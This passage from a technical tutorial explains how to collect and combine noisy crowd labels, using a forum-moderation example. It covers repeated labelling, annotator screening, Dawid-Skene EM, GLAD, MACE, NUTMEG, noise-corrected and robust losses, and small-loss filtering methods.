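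Those two comparisons treated items as free, which is true of the forum's comments but not of medical scans. If obtaining an item costs three times as much as one label, an item with one label costs 4 units and an item with five labels costs 8. At these prices, with labels that were 60% accurate, taking the majority of five labels gave better models for the same money than buying one label per item on 11 of the 12 datasets, and tied on the other.

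*Learning From Noisy Singly-labeled Data* (Khetan, Lipton and Anandkumar, 2017) makes a stronger case for single labels. They estimate each annotator's reliability from how often that person agrees with the model being trained, so the method works even when no two people label the same item. For two classes and equally good annotators, their theory, which compares upper limits on the model's error rather than the errors themselves, favours one label per item once annotator accuracy reaches 82.5%. In their experiments, single labels were better even at much lower accuracy. On CIFAR-10, they gave the best model for a fixed budget even though only about one in five simulated annotators was always right and the rest guessed. Single labels also gave the best results with real workers' labels on MS-COCO, a collection of photographs of everyday scenes.

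The advantage of labeling each item only once depends on the training method. When Khetan and colleagues used a standard method that judges annotators only by comparing them with one another, five labels per item worked better than one. A project that plans to label everything once should therefore record who gave each label and collect many labels from each annotator.

Another option is to collect repeat labels only for items where they are likely to help. Sheng and colleagues gave every item three labels, then added more where both the existing labels and the model left the answer uncertain. When annotators were right 60% of the time, the models' average score was 79.5%, compared with 73.7% when the extra labels were spread evenly. Choosing the items with the most evenly split labels worked badly, because the extra labels kept going to the same few items. Labels can stay fairly evenly split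 after the answer is clear. If annotators are right 60% of the time, the majority in a 600 to 400 split is almost certainly correct.

### When the errors are not independent

The majority formula fails when annotators share a private rule. Suppose 30% of the comments in a dataset quote an insult, the owners allow such comments, and every annotator applies Anna's rule consistently. Each annotator is right on 70% of the comments, as in the budget example, but they are all wrong on the same 30%, so a majority of three or five is also right on 70%. In Kohli's formula φ is 1, which means that any number of annotators provides only as much information as one.

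If the annotators also slip 10% of the time, collecting more labels per comment makes the final labels on quoted insults less accurate. A single label on a quoted insult is right only when the annotator slips, which is 10% of the time. A majority of three is right 2.8% of the time, and a majority of five 0.9%. On the other comments, three labels raise accuracy from 90% to 97.2%, so a spot check that happens to miss the quoted insults would suggest that repeated labeling works well.

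Sheng and colleagues simulated independent errors but expected real annotators' errors to be correlated. Before paying for three labels on every comment, the forum should have a moderator check a small sample of majority labels, sorted by type of comment. If the mistakes cluster in one type, it should spend the money on explaining the rule for that type instead.

### Test items and screening

Projects usually screen out careless annotators by using items with known answers, either in a test beforehand or hidden among the ordinary work. Hakimi and colleagues gave eight recruits a 50-item test and kept six. Professional annotators don't necessarily cost more than crowdworkers, but their work still needs checking. Ke and colleagues spent $4,078 on professional annotators for about 52,500 labels, or roughly 8 cents each, the same as the TikTok crowdworkers' labels, but agreement was low on some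 of their tasks.

Short tests are unreliable. With a pass mark of 80%, an annotator who is right 90% of the time passes a 20-item test 96% of the time, but one who is right 70% of the time passes 24% of the time. With 50 items, the pass rates are 99% and 8%. About half the test comments should be violations, so that a spammer who always clicks "allowed" fails. The results can also be used to weight annotators' votes, which raised accuracy by about four percentage points on one of Snow and colleagues' tasks.

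Screening can also remove careful people who read the rules differently. Suppose the forum had tested its annotators before deciding about quoted insults, and five of the 20 test comments quoted an insult that the answer key treated as allowed. Ben, who slips 10% of the time, would pass 96% of the time. Anna slips just as rarely, but because she disagrees with the key on quoted insults, she would pass only about 11% of the time. The remaining annotators would agree with one another, so the owners might never notice the gap in their guidelines. Removing people who often disagree with the majority carries the same risk.

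The forum should therefore exclude people only for failing items that have one answer under any reasonable reading of the guidelines, such as a plain insult or a comment about gardening. It should discuss wrong answers on disputed points with the annotator. Once the owners have published their rule on quoted insults, the test can include those too, because a wrong answer then means the annotator has missed the rule or rejects it.

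A survey of members' opinions has no right answer on whether a quoted insult should be allowed, so the owners can only test whether people are reading the comments. They could show a few comments twice or ask what a comment was about. The second check would also catch a spammer who always clicks "allowed".

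## Combining several labels into one

Once the forum has several labels for each comment, it needs to combine them into a single class or probability to train on. Most projects take a majority vote, which gives a careful annotator's label no more weight than a spammer's. Ibrahim and colleagues point out that majority voting implicitly assumes that all annotators are equally reliable and that their errors are independent.

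### One good annotator against two poor ones

Suppose two annotators who are each right 60% of the time mark a comment "violates", and a third who is right 90% of the time marks it "allowed". Suppose also that the two answers were equally likely before anyone labelled the comment. If it violates the rules, the chance of getting these three labels is 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.1, or 0.036. If it doesn't, the chance is 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.9, or 0.144. The probability of "violates" is therefore

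0.036 / (0.036 + 0.144) = 0.2

The comment is probably fine, although the majority flagged it. If only 10% of the forum's comments violate the rules, the probability that this one does falls further, to about 0.03.

The calculation in effect gives each vote a weight of ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the annotator's accuracy. The weight is 0.41 at 60% accuracy and 2.20 at 90%, so six annotators at 60% are needed to outvote one at 90%. If votes were weighted by accuracy instead, the two weaker annotators here would outvote the stronger one, because 0.6 + 0.6 is more than 0.9. An annotator who mixes up the two buttons and is right only 10% of the time has a weight of −2.20, so their labels, once reversed, are as useful as the best annotator's.

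### Dawid and Skene's model

The forum knows neither its annotators' accuracies nor the true labels, and it would need one to estimate the other. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate both together. They were studying errors in medical records, where it can be impossible to find out a patient's true answer.

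Their model gives each item a true class that nobody observes. A share πₖ of all items belongs to class k. Each annotator j has a confusion matrix Aⱼ, in which Aⱼ(k, l) is the probability of reporting class l when the true class is k. Once the true class is known, the annotators' labels are independent of one another, so their probabilities multiply:

P(labels on item i | true class k) = Πⱼ Aⱼ(k, lᵢⱼ)

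Here lᵢⱼ is the label that annotator j gave to item i, and the product covers everyone who labelled the item.

Expectation-maximisation, or EM, fits the model by alternating between two steps. The expectation step takes the current matrices as correct and calculates the probability rᵢ(k) that item i belongs to class k:

rᵢ(k) = πₖ Πⱼ Aⱼ(k, lᵢⱼ) / Σₘ πₘ Πⱼ Aⱼ(m, lᵢⱼ)

This is the calculation that gave 0.2 above, extended to any number of classes and annotators. The maximisation step takes those probabilities as correct and re-estimates the matrices and the class shares:

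Aⱼ(k, l) = Σᵢ rᵢ(k) [lᵢⱼ = l] / Σᵢ rᵢ(k)

πₖ = the average of rᵢ(k) over all items

The square bracket is 1 if annotator j gave item i the label l and 0 otherwise, and the sums run over the items that annotator j labelled. Each item counts partly towards every class because there are no reference labels, which would reduce the calculation to simple counting.

Say one of the two 60% annotators has labelled five comments, the first of which is the comment from the example:

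| Comment | Current probability of "violates" | Annotator's label |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | Violates |
| 2 | 0.9 | Violates |
| 3 | 0.7 | Allowed |
| 4 | 0.1 | Allowed |
| 5 | 0.1 | Allowed |

The probabilities add up to 2.0, so the annotator has seen the equivalent of two violating comments and three allowed ones. The annotator flagged comments 1 and 2, which contribute 0.2 + 0.9 = 1.1 of the two violations. The estimated chance of catching a violation is therefore 1.1/2.0, or 0.55. The same two comments contribute 0.8 + 0.1 = 0.9 of the three allowed comments, so the estimated chance of a false flag is 0.9/3.0, or 0.30. The new matrix is

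| True class | Marks "violates" | Marks "allowed" |
|---|---|---|
| Violates | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| Allowed | 0.30 | 0.70 |

The next expectation step uses this matrix, and the two steps repeat until the estimates stabilize. EM is fast on a modern computer, although Dawid and Skene called it "slow but sure". Ibrahim and colleagues report a run of 3.2 seconds on 19,033 items with 762 annotators. However, EM can stop at a solution that is better than similar ones but not the best overall.

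The gains over majority vote can be large. Ibrahim and colleagues report that Dawid and Skene's method cut the error rate on three sets of Mechanical Turk labels from 34.9% to 30.0%, from 21.3% to 12.0% and from 10.3% to 7.3%.

### Where to start, and what to do with few labels

The procedure uses only the agreements and disagreements among annotators, so it can't determine which class is which. Swapping the true class of every comment and the two rows of every matrix leaves the model's fit to the labels unchanged, but annotators who were estimated to be right 90% of the time are now estimated to be right 10% of the time. With ten classes there are 3,628,800 equivalent solutions, one for each ordering of the classes.

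The usual remedy is to start EM from the majority vote, which leads to the sensible solution if most labels are right. Wullschleger, Zarharan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Crowds with Unsupervised Item Response Models*, argue that a swap is likely only when more than half the labels are wrong, and that such data would be uninformative anyway. But a few reference labels would reveal the swap and make such data usable.

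Two annotators are not enough to estimate the matrices, however many items they label. With two classes, the table of their joint answers has four cells that add up to 1, so it gives three independent numbers. The model has five unknowns, two for each matrix and one for the class shares. A third annotator gives seven numbers for seven unknowns, and Ibrahim and colleagues describe proofs that three annotators can suffice under mild conditions. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) used the method with only two language models as annotators, but took the starting values from 400 human labels. With so few annotators, the result depends heavily on those values, so the human labels matter more than the models' agreement.

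The matrix is also hard to estimate for annotators who have labelled few items. A matrix for ten classes has 90 free numbers, but in one music dataset with ten genres the average annotator gave only 67 labels. Smoothing handles this by adding a small number of imaginary labels to each cell, with more on the diagonal, where the correct answers are. The GitHub study added 2.0 to each diagonal cell and 0.5 to the others. In the five-comment example, this would raise the estimated chance of catching a violation from 0.55 to (1.1 + 2.0)/(2.0 + 2.5), or 0.69. After a thousand real labels, the imaginary ones would hardly change the estimate.

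These weights can also include a strong prior judgement of an annotator's reliability. *VGGSounder* (2025), a test set of videos with sound, credited its in-house experts with 50 imaginary correct labels each so that their votes would count heavily from the start, even though they had no record on the crowd task. It also held the answers fixed for items that already had trusted labels.

Chen, Feng and Zhang (2025), in *Understanding the Essence*, estimate two shared confusion matrices from everyone's labels and describe each annotator as a mixture of the two. Averaged over 11 datasets, their method labelled 74.7% of items correctly, compared with 69.9% for majority vote and 70.5% for Dawid and Skene's method. Dawid and Skene's small advantage over majority vote could have been due to chance. On a dataset of 100 items and 1,000 labels, three more elaborate versions of their model got about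 33% right, while the original got 41%. Extra detail in the model seems to reduce accuracy when there is too little data to estimate it.

### Hard items

Dawid and Skene's matrices assume that an annotator is as likely to mislabel a comment about gardening as a quoted insult, provided both are allowed. In *Whose Vote Should Count More* (2009), Whitehill, Ruvolo and colleagues added item difficulty for problems with two classes. Their model, GLAD, gives each annotator an ability aⱼ and each item an easiness uᵢ, which is always positive:

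P(annotator j is right on item i) = σ(aⱼ uᵢ), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x))

An annotator with an ability of 2 is right 88% of the time on an item with an easiness of 1 and 55% of the time on one with an easiness of 0.1, and on the hardest items every annotator is guessing. Ability can also be negative, in which case the model reverses the annotator's votes. Whitehill and colleagues attribute negative ability to malice or "a consistent misunderstanding".

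In a simulation with 50 annotators and equal numbers of hard and easy images, GLAD mislabelled 4.5% of images, Dawid and Skene's method 8.4% and majority vote 11.2%. The paper describes 25 good annotators for every bad one, with good annotators right on 95% of the hard images and bad ones on 54%. Majority vote would almost never fail with that ratio, so the simulation presumably used 25 bad annotators for every good one. When workers judged whether smiles in 160 real photographs were genuine, GLAD matched the experts on 78.1% of the images and majority vote on 71.9%, a difference of ten images.

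Item response theory, which psychologists developed to analyse exams, models difficulty differently. Annotators take the place of students and items the place of questions. The simplest version subtracts the item's difficulty dᵢ from the annotator's ability:

P(right) = σ(aⱼ − dᵢ)

Two extensions add a slope sᵢ, which sets how sharply an item separates good annotators from poor ones, and a guessing rate gᵢ, which even the weakest annotators achieve:

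P(right) = σ(sᵢ(aⱼ − dᵢ))

P(right) = gᵢ + (1 − gᵢ) σ(sᵢ(aⱼ − dᵢ))

In the simplest version, an annotator with an ability of 2 is right only 12% of the time on an item with a difficulty of 4. Most people can therefore get a misleading item wrong, such as a photo of a deer that looks like a horse. In GLAD, by contrast, difficulty alone can at worst reduce a competent annotator to guessing.

Unlike exam boards, Wullschleger and colleagues fit these models without knowing the right answers. They start from the majority vote and alternate between estimating the labels and estimating the annotators' abilities and the items' difficulties. They also combine the formulas with confusion matrices, so that difficulty affects how often an annotator is wrong and the matrix describes which wrong answers are likely.

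### Spammers

MACE, from Hovy, Berg-Kirkpatrick and colleagues (2013), in *Learning Whom to Trust with MACE*, is aimed at workers who give bad labels to earn more money. It assumes that annotator j pays attention to an item with probability tⱼ and then always gives the true label. The rest of the time, the annotator picks a label without regard to the item, choosing label l with probability cⱼ(l):

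P(label l | true class k) = tⱼ [l = k] + (1 − tⱼ) cⱼ(l)

For the spammer who always clicks "allowed", t is 0 and c puts all the probability on "allowed". The formula also fits Carol's earlier matrix, in which she catches 80% of violations and wrongly flags 5% of allowed comments. Her matrix matches someone who pays attention 75% of the time and otherwise clicks "allowed" four times out of five.

With two classes, MACE can represent the error rates of any annotator who does better than chance, so it differs little from Dawid and Skene's model. With ten classes, it has ten parameters per annotator, compared with 90 in Dawid and Skene's model, which helps when labels are scarce. But it can't represent someone who pays attention but confuses two particular classes, such as deer and horses.

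### How much the methods gain

Wullschleger and colleagues compared these methods on six datasets with both crowd labels and trusted reference labels. Dopanim contains photos of animals that look alike, and SentimentPolarity contains film reviews. In RTE, annotators judge whether one sentence follows from another. The two CIFAR datasets contain the same kind of small photos but differ greatly in the number of labels per image.

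| Dataset | Labels per item | Average annotator's accuracy | Majority vote's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dopanim | 5.0 | 65.6% | 80.8% |
| MusicGenres | 4.2 | 73.3% | 69.7% |
| RTE | 10.0 | 83.6% | 89.3% |
| SentimentPolarity | 5.6 | 77.1% | 88.5% |
| CIFAR-10H | 51.4 | 94.9% | 99.2% |
| CIFAR-10N | 3.0 | 82.1% | 91.2% |

Majority vote alone accounts for most of the improvement on five of the datasets. The exception is MusicGenres, where the vote does worse than the average annotator. That average counts every annotator equally, however many clips they labelled. Herde and colleagues found in their earlier comparison that only 56% of the individual labels are right, so the annotators who labelled the most clips must have been among the least accurate.

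Majority voting on RTE is also less accurate than expected. If ten annotators were each right 84% of the time and erred independently, their majority would be right about 99% of the time. The busiest workers may again have been worse than average, and annotators probably also tended to get the same items wrong.

The next table gives each method's F1 score out of 100. The two item response columns use the simplest formula, the first without confusion matrices and the second with them. The RTE scores also cover the RTE test items.

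| Dataset | Majority | Dawid-Skene | GLAD | MACE | Item response | Item response with matrices |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dopanim | 81.2 | 84.3 | 82.4 | 82.3 | 82.5 | 84.6 |
| MusicGenres | 69.4 | 77.1 | 78.8 | 79.8 | 79.6 | 78.6 |
| RTE | 91.7 | 92.9 | 92.6 | 92.2 | 91.9 | 93.1 |
| SentimentPolarity | 88.9 | 91.5 | 91.8 | 91.6 | 91.8 | 91.7 |
| CIFAR-10H | 99.3 | 99.3 | 99.2 | 99.3 | 99.3 | 99.3 |
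| CIFAR-10N | 91.2 | 90.8 | 91.2 | 91.1 | 91.2 | 91.5 |

Weighting annotators helps most on MusicGenres, where a vote gives the busiest annotators too much influence. Confusion matrices help on Dopanim, where people mix up particular pairs of species. These methods gain nothing over voting when each image has 51 labels, and Dawid and Skene's method does slightly worse than voting when each image has three.

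Item response models had the best F1 score on four of the six datasets, but they beat the best older method by only 0.1 to 0.3 points. The comparison also included six versions of them, which gave them more chances to come first. These margins are too small to justify choosing one method over another.

The probabilities improved more than the labels did. Wullschleger and colleagues measured them with the Brier score, the average squared difference between predicted probabilities and the truth, where lower is better. On CIFAR-10N, GLAD and majority vote had the same F1 score, but GLAD's Brier score was 0.131 and majority vote's was 0.177. Better probabilities matter to projects that train on soft labels or send uncertain items to a moderator.

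These methods have a larger advantage over majority vote when some annotators are very bad. When Wullschleger and colleagues replaced some Dopanim annotators' labels with random ones, the advantage grew with the number of annotators replaced. *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) simulated 12 annotators, two of them adversarial, with three labels per item. Dawid and Skene's method scored 0.882 and majority vote 0.812. Replacing the two adversaries with mediocre annotators cut the gap from seven points to about three. The simulated annotators made their errors independently, as Dawid and Skene's model assumes, but real annotators may not.

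### When a group shares a private rule

Suppose five annotators label 1,000 comments, of which 100 are plain insults, 100 are quoted insults and 800 are harmless. Ben and Carol follow the owners' rule, which allows quoted insults. The other three follow Anna's rule and flag them. Each annotator misapplies their own rule 10% of the time.

A majority vote marks about 78 of the 100 quoted insults as violations, and Dawid and Skene's method starts from those labels. Ben and Carol therefore appear to miss many violations. When the estimates settle, they appear to catch only about half, while Anna's group appears to catch about 90%. Judged by the owners' rule, all five catch 90%, and Anna's group makes the extra errors. In MACE's terms, Anna's group would be paying attention about 80% of the time, and Ben and Carol, who follow the rule, about 42%.

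Dawid and Skene's method produces final labels no better than the majority vote's, and its probabilities are worse. When Anna's group flags a quoted insult and Ben and Carol object, the 3 to 2 vote at least shows that the annotators disagree, but Dawid and Skene's method gives "violates" a probability of about 0.98. A model trained on that probability would learn to apply Anna's rule with great confidence, and an owner who read the reliability scores might dismiss Ben and Carol.

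The method fails because it assumes that annotators label independently of one another within each true class. Three people who share a rule agree far more often than independent annotators would, and under that assumption so much agreement can only mean that they are right. Wullschleger and colleagues warn that ability scores may be biased against people who hold valid minority views.

Shared errors cause the same problem when the annotators are language models. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) used Dawid and Skene's method to estimate, without reference labels, an upper limit on how often two models agree on a false claim. The real rate could exceed that limit, because the method treats agreement on a false claim as evidence that the claim is true. With Kohli's nine language models, the method was right on 70.7% of sentence pairs, and majority vote was right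 on 72.0%.

Ghosh, Divaaniaazar and colleagues (2026), in *Label Curation Using Agentic AI*, had better results with AI models that labelled images and videos. Dawid and Skene's method beat majority vote on all four of their datasets, for example by 82.7% to 76.9% on photos of food. The largest gains came with three or four annotators. On bird photos the method won by 91.5% to 85.8%, but one of the four annotators was simulated and made random errors, and these methods handle that kind of annotator best.

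Ibrahim and colleagues describe methods that model the groups by first clustering annotators whose answers are unusually correlated, then estimating one collective answer per cluster and combining those answers. In a simulation with 80 annotators, this worked better than ignoring the groups. On the forum, it would stop Anna's group from deciding the label just by being larger, but the two clusters would still give opposite answers on quoted insults, and the labels would provide no basis for choosing between them.

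### One answer for each group

*NUTMEG* extends MACE by giving each item a separate true label for each group of annotators, rather than a single true label for everyone. In this model, attentive annotators give their own group's label, while inattentive ones pick a label without regard to the item. If Anna's group and Ben's group were known in advance, the method could record "violates" for one and "allowed" for the other, and still identify a spammer in either group.

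The paper first tested NUTMEG on simulated data, with 150 annotators split 80/20 into a majority and a minority, and 500 items with five labels each. The two groups held opposite opinions on some items. As the share of these items grew, MACE, majority vote and Dawid and Skene's method got more of the minority's opinions wrong. NUTMEG recovered most of them, with little loss of accuracy for the majority. Its estimates of each annotator's reliability correlated at 0.81 with the true values, compared with 0.58 for MACE.

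Capturing a small group's opinions takes many labels per item. Five labels per item gave 92% accuracy on the minority's opinions when it made up 30% of annotators, but more than 15 would have been needed when it made up 10%. In both cases, the minority contributes roughly 1.5 labels per item. With five randomly assigned annotators and a 10% minority, 59% of items would have no minority label, so recruiting more people from the group is a better use of money than buying more labels from everyone.

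The simulation assumed, as *NUTMEG* does, that everyone in a group agrees when paying attention, so real ratings of politeness and offensiveness were a harder test. *NUTMEG* grouped annotators by gender, age, race or education, and trained a language model to predict the distribution of ratings that new annotators in each group would give. For politeness, training on *NUTMEG*'s labels gave better predictions than training on the raw labels or on labels from majority vote or MACE. For offensiveness, the methods did not differ significantly.

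The mixed result fits Orlikowski and colleagues' finding that demographic profiles do little to predict how an unfamiliar person will rate a text. If Anna and Ben belong to the same demographic group, *NUTMEG* has to treat one side of their dispute over quoted insults as inattention, which is the same mistake MACE makes. The method also requires the forum to collect and protect personal information about its annotators. The paper suggests using groups based on labelling behaviour instead, but didn't test them.

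## Training on one noisy label per item

The methods in the last section compare annotators with one another, so they require a record of who gave each label. Many datasets lack that record or contain only a merged label for each item. Suppose the forum inherits such a dataset, with thousands of comments and one label for each, and some of the labels are wrong. It can still adjust the loss for known error rates, choose a loss that is less sensitive to wrong labels, or try to find and remove the wrong labels.

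### Undoing known error rates

Suppose annotators flip one label in five at random, in both directions. Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues (2013), in *Learning with Noisy Labels*, looked for a replacement loss that would equal the ordinary loss on the true label once averaged over the flips. Write L(V) and L(A) for the ordinary losses on the labels "violates" and "allowed", and B(V) and B(A) for their replacements. A comment that truly violates gets the label "violates" 80% of the time, and one that doesn't gets it 20% of the time, so the replacements must satisfy

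0.8 B(V) + 0.2 B(A) = L(V)

0.2 B(V) + 0.8 B(A) = L(A)

Multiplying the first equation by 0.8 and the second by 0.2, then subtracting, leaves 0.6 B(V) = 0.8 L(V) − 0.2 L(A), or

B(V) = 1.33 L(V) − 0.33 L(A)

B(A) has the same form with the two classes swapped. With more than two classes, the weights come from the inverse of the noise matrix T. *Making Deep Neural Networks Robust to Label Noise* calls this backward correction because applying the inverse takes one step back through the noise.

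Suppose a comment's true label is "violates" and the model gives that label a probability of 0.9. The ordinary losses are 0.105 for "violates" and 2.303 for "allowed", and the corrected losses are −0.627 and 3.035. If the label has a 20% chance of being flipped, the average corrected loss is 0.8 × (−0.627) + 0.2 × 3.035 = 0.105, which equals the ordinary loss on the true label.

The correction increases variance. It widens the gap between the two possible losses from 2.20 to 3.66, a factor of 1/(1 − 0.2 − 0.2), or 1.67, so the variance caused by the flips is 2.8 times as large. At a flip rate of 40%, the weights are 3 and −2 and the variance is 25 times as large. When the two error rates add up to 1, as they do for the spammer who always clicks "allowed", the formula divides by zero.

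Corrected losses can also be negative, and with cross-entropy they have no lower limit. As the model's probability for the label an item was given approaches 1, the −0.33 L(A) term goes to minus infinity. A network large enough to memorise its training labels can therefore keep lowering the loss by memorising them.

Forward correction leaves the labels' losses alone and adds the noise to the model's prediction. If the model gives "violates" a probability p, the label should read "violates" with probability 0.8p + 0.2(1 − p), or 0.2 + 0.6p. Training compares this converted figure with the label:

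loss = −ln(0.2 + 0.6p) for "violates"

For comments that all violate, 80% of the labels are "violates", so the loss is lowest when 0.2 + 0.6p = 0.8, which gives p = 1. After training, the forum uses p without the conversion. Forward correction has a weaker guarantee than backward correction, because it preserves the best model under clean labels but not the loss of every model. However, it doesn't require inverting a matrix, and the loss always stays between 0.22 and 1.61. Forward correction did better than backward correction in the experiments in *Making Deep Neural Networks Robust to Label Noise*.

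That result also depends on the network not memorising the labels. Zhang and Sabuncu (2018), in *Generalized Cross Entropy Loss for Training Deep Neural Networks with Noisy Labels*, pointed out that −ln(0.2 + 0.6p) keeps falling until p reaches 1. A network that can fit each label separately will therefore reach the same solution as it would with ordinary cross-entropy, even if the noise matrix is correct. *Label Noise* suggests a partial remedy, which is to keep the training loss from falling below the minimum that the noise implies. With 20% flips and otherwise clear-cut comments, that minimum is −0.8 ln 0.8 − 0.2 ln 0.2, or 0.50. An average training loss of 0.3 would mean that the network had started to memorise.

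If the forum only needs a yes-or-no decision, it can move the cut-off instead. Natarajan and colleagues showed that the right cut-off for a model trained on noisy labels is (1 − miss rate + false-flag rate)/2. Carol's matrix has a miss rate of 0.20 and a false-flag rate of 0.05, which gives a cut-off of 0.425. That cut-off would catch the ambiguous comments that a model trained on her labels missed at 0.5. When the two error rates are equal, the cut-off stays at 0.5, so with plenty of data the correction changes the model's probabilities but not its decisions.

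### Estimating the error rates

*Making Deep Neural Networks Robust to Label Noise* estimates the noise matrix from "perfect examples", items that certainly belong to one class. If a model trained on the noisy labels gives "violates" a probability of 0.8 for a blatant insult, the remaining 0.2 must come from label errors, so 0.8 and 0.2 form the first row of the matrix. The method fails if the network has memorised the example's label. It also measures errors on the easiest comments, where annotators make the fewest mistakes.

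Bucarelli, Purificato and colleagues (2026), in *When Annotators Disagree*, use agreement between annotators, a figure that projects often publish even when they release only merged labels. Suppose two annotators each err with probability e, independently of each other, and a wrong label is equally likely to be any of the other K − 1 classes. They agree when both are right or both make the same mistake:

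agreement = (1 − e)² + e²/(K − 1)

For two classes, this gives e = (1 − √(2 × agreement − 1))/2. Ben and Carol agree 82% of the time, so e is (1 − √0.64)/2, or 10%, which matches each annotator's actual error rate. (A second solution, 90%, would apply if the annotators were usually wrong.) The 10% rate is for one annotator's labels. If the file contains the majority label of three such annotators, the rate to correct for is 2.8%.

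The paper also gives a version for projects that report only Cohen's kappa: e = (1 − 1/K)(1 − √kappa). It requires the classes to be equally common and can be far off when they aren't. If 10% of the forum's comments violate the rules and each annotator mislabels 10% of comments, kappa is 0.39, and the formula gives an error rate of 19% instead of 10%.

The estimate fails when annotators follow different rules. Anna and Ben agree on only 18% of quoted insults, which puts a negative number under the square root. The problem is harder to spot in a whole dataset. If quoted insults make up 5% of comments, Anna and Ben agree on 79% overall, and the formula gives a plausible error rate of 12%, which is wrong for both kinds of comment. Both annotators are wrong 10% of the time on ordinary comments, and one of them is wrong 90% of the time on quoted insults. Which one depends on the rule the owners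 want. If all the annotators shared Anna's rule, agreement would return to 82% and the estimate to 10%, but 90% of the labels on quoted insults would be wrong by Ben's rule.

Correcting with such an estimate makes matters slightly worse. When Anna supplies 60% of the labels on quoted insults, the uncorrected model gives "violates" a probability of 0.58. Forward correction for a 10% slip rate raises this to 0.60, Anna's share of the labels, because it removes the effect of the slips but not of the disagreement between annotators.

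Bucarelli and colleagues used their estimated matrices to combine several labels per picture into a soft label. This improved on majority vote much less with real labels than with simulated ones, whose errors were independent, as the method assumes. With human labels for CIFAR-10, test accuracy was 74.1%, against 73.6% for majority vote. With simulated labels for photographs of rubbish, it was 73.6%, against 68.2% for majority vote.

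### Losses that react less to wrong labels

Some losses need no estimate of the error rate, at least in theory. A loss is symmetric if its values for all the possible labels add up to the same constant C, whatever the model predicts:

L(p, 1) + L(p, 2) + … + L(p, K) = C

Mean absolute error meets this condition. Its value for label y is 2 − 2p(y), and since the probabilities add up to 1, the sum over all K labels is always 2K − 2. Cross-entropy doesn't meet it. With two classes, its values for the two labels add up to 1.39 when the model gives each class a probability of 0.5, and to 3.05 when it gives one class 0.95.

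The constant sum is useful because symmetric noise spreads the wrong labels evenly. If a share δ of labels is wrong, the expected loss on a noisy label is

(1 − δ) L(p, y) + δ/(K − 1) × (C − L(p, y))

The loss on the true label y appears in both terms, and collecting them gives (1 − δK/(K − 1)) L(p, y) plus a constant. With two classes and 20% of labels flipped, the clean loss is multiplied by 0.6, so the same model minimises both the noisy and the clean loss. This holds as long as the true class is still the most common label. For noise that depends on the class, the proof also requires that the model can reach zero loss on the true labels.

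Zhang and Sabuncu found that absolute error is a poor loss to train with. On clean labels for CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, it reached at most 38.29% accuracy in 2,000 epochs, or passes through the data. Cross-entropy reached 39.92% after seven. They proposed a compromise, generalised cross-entropy:

loss = (1 − p^q)/q

Here p is the probability of the given label, and q, which stood for a label share earlier, is now a setting between 0 and 1. As q approaches 0, the formula approaches cross-entropy, and at q = 1 it equals absolute error up to a constant factor.

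A small increase in p, the probability the model gives the label on file, lowers the loss by an amount proportional to the weight p^(q − 1). When p is 0.05, this weight is 20 for cross-entropy, about 2.5 for q = 0.7 and 1 for absolute error. A lower weight protects the model if the label is a mistake, but it slows learning if the label is correct and the model hasn't learned it yet.

Absolute error gives hard items little influence on training, although those weights make it look as if it treats all items equally. Training changes the scores behind the probabilities, and when p is near 0, changing the score barely changes p. At p = 0.05, the gradient with respect to the score has size 0.95 for cross-entropy, 0.12 for q = 0.7 and 0.05 for absolute error. With 100 classes, an untrained network gives each label a probability of about 0.01, so nearly every item starts with about a hundredth of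 the gradient under absolute error that it would have under cross-entropy, which explains much of the slow start on CIFAR-100.

Robust losses also settle on different probabilities when labels conflict. Setting the slope of the average loss to zero gives these outputs for "violates" on the forum:

| Comment | Share of "violates" labels | Cross-entropy | Generalised, q = 0.7 | Absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
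| Plain insult | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.999 | 1 |
| Quoted insult, Anna supplies 60% | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.75 | 1 |
| Quoted insult, equal shares | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.14 | 0 |

For plain insults this is what the forum wants, since the 10% of "allowed" labels are slips. For quoted insults, absolute error turns a 58% share into certainty. Asymmetric losses, a newer group, are defined so that the best prediction must put all its probability on the most common label. Hu and Ma (2026) build losses of this kind in *Robust Losses from Univariate Base Functions for Noisy-Label Learning* and state the underlying assumption that every item has exactly one correct label.

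These losses slow memorisation but do not reliably prevent it. Hu and Ma trained networks on CIFAR-100 with generalised cross-entropy and with an earlier asymmetric loss. Under several kinds of label noise, including human errors, test accuracy rose quickly and then levelled off or fell as the networks began to fit the wrong labels.

### Keeping the labels that fit

Because networks often learn the majority pattern before they memorise exceptions, the simplest defence is to stop training early. Several methods from 2018 to 2020 also rely on this order. Co-Teaching trains two networks, each of which picks the items with the smallest losses for the other to learn from. DivideMix uses loss to split the items into a probably clean group and a probably mislabelled one, then trains on the second group as if it had no labels. Early-learning regularisation keeps every item but penalises the network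 for moving away from its earlier predictions. *Learning from Noisy Labels with Deep Neural Networks* (2020), a survey, describes a related approach called label refurbishment, which replaces each label with a weighted mix of that label and the model's prediction.

All of these methods treat a label as suspect when the model gives it a low probability. Suppose five comments in 10,000 contain a local slang insult that is too rare for the model to have learned. The model gives "violates" a probability of 0.05, so each correct label has a loss of 3.00. If an annotator mistakenly marks a plain insult as acceptable, and the model gives "violates" a probability of 0.95, that wrong label also has a loss of 3.00. A filter that uses loss to remove the mistake will therefore also remove the correct labels on the slang comments.

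Li and Wang (2026), in *Beyond Small-Loss*, found that Co-Teaching can fail on rare classes. They used photographs of skin lesions in eight diagnostic classes, the most common about 54 times as frequent as the rarest, and changed 40% of the labels to a similar-looking diagnosis. Co-Teaching classified 68.1% of test images correctly but recognised no cases in three rare classes, including squamous cell carcinoma, a cancer. Its average accuracy per class was 35.1%, compared with 53.6% for ordinary training with no noise handling. On blood-cell images with fairly even classes and the same amount of noise, Co-Teaching scored 94.1% and ordinary training 82.3%.

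Co-Teaching ranks all the items together by loss, so a class that is hard to learn can disappear from training and never be learned. Keeping the lowest-loss items within each class would avoid that, but it would let through more wrong labels in the classes where most errors are. Even with clean labels, Co-Teaching, DivideMix and early-learning regularisation scored five to six points below ordinary training on the skin images.

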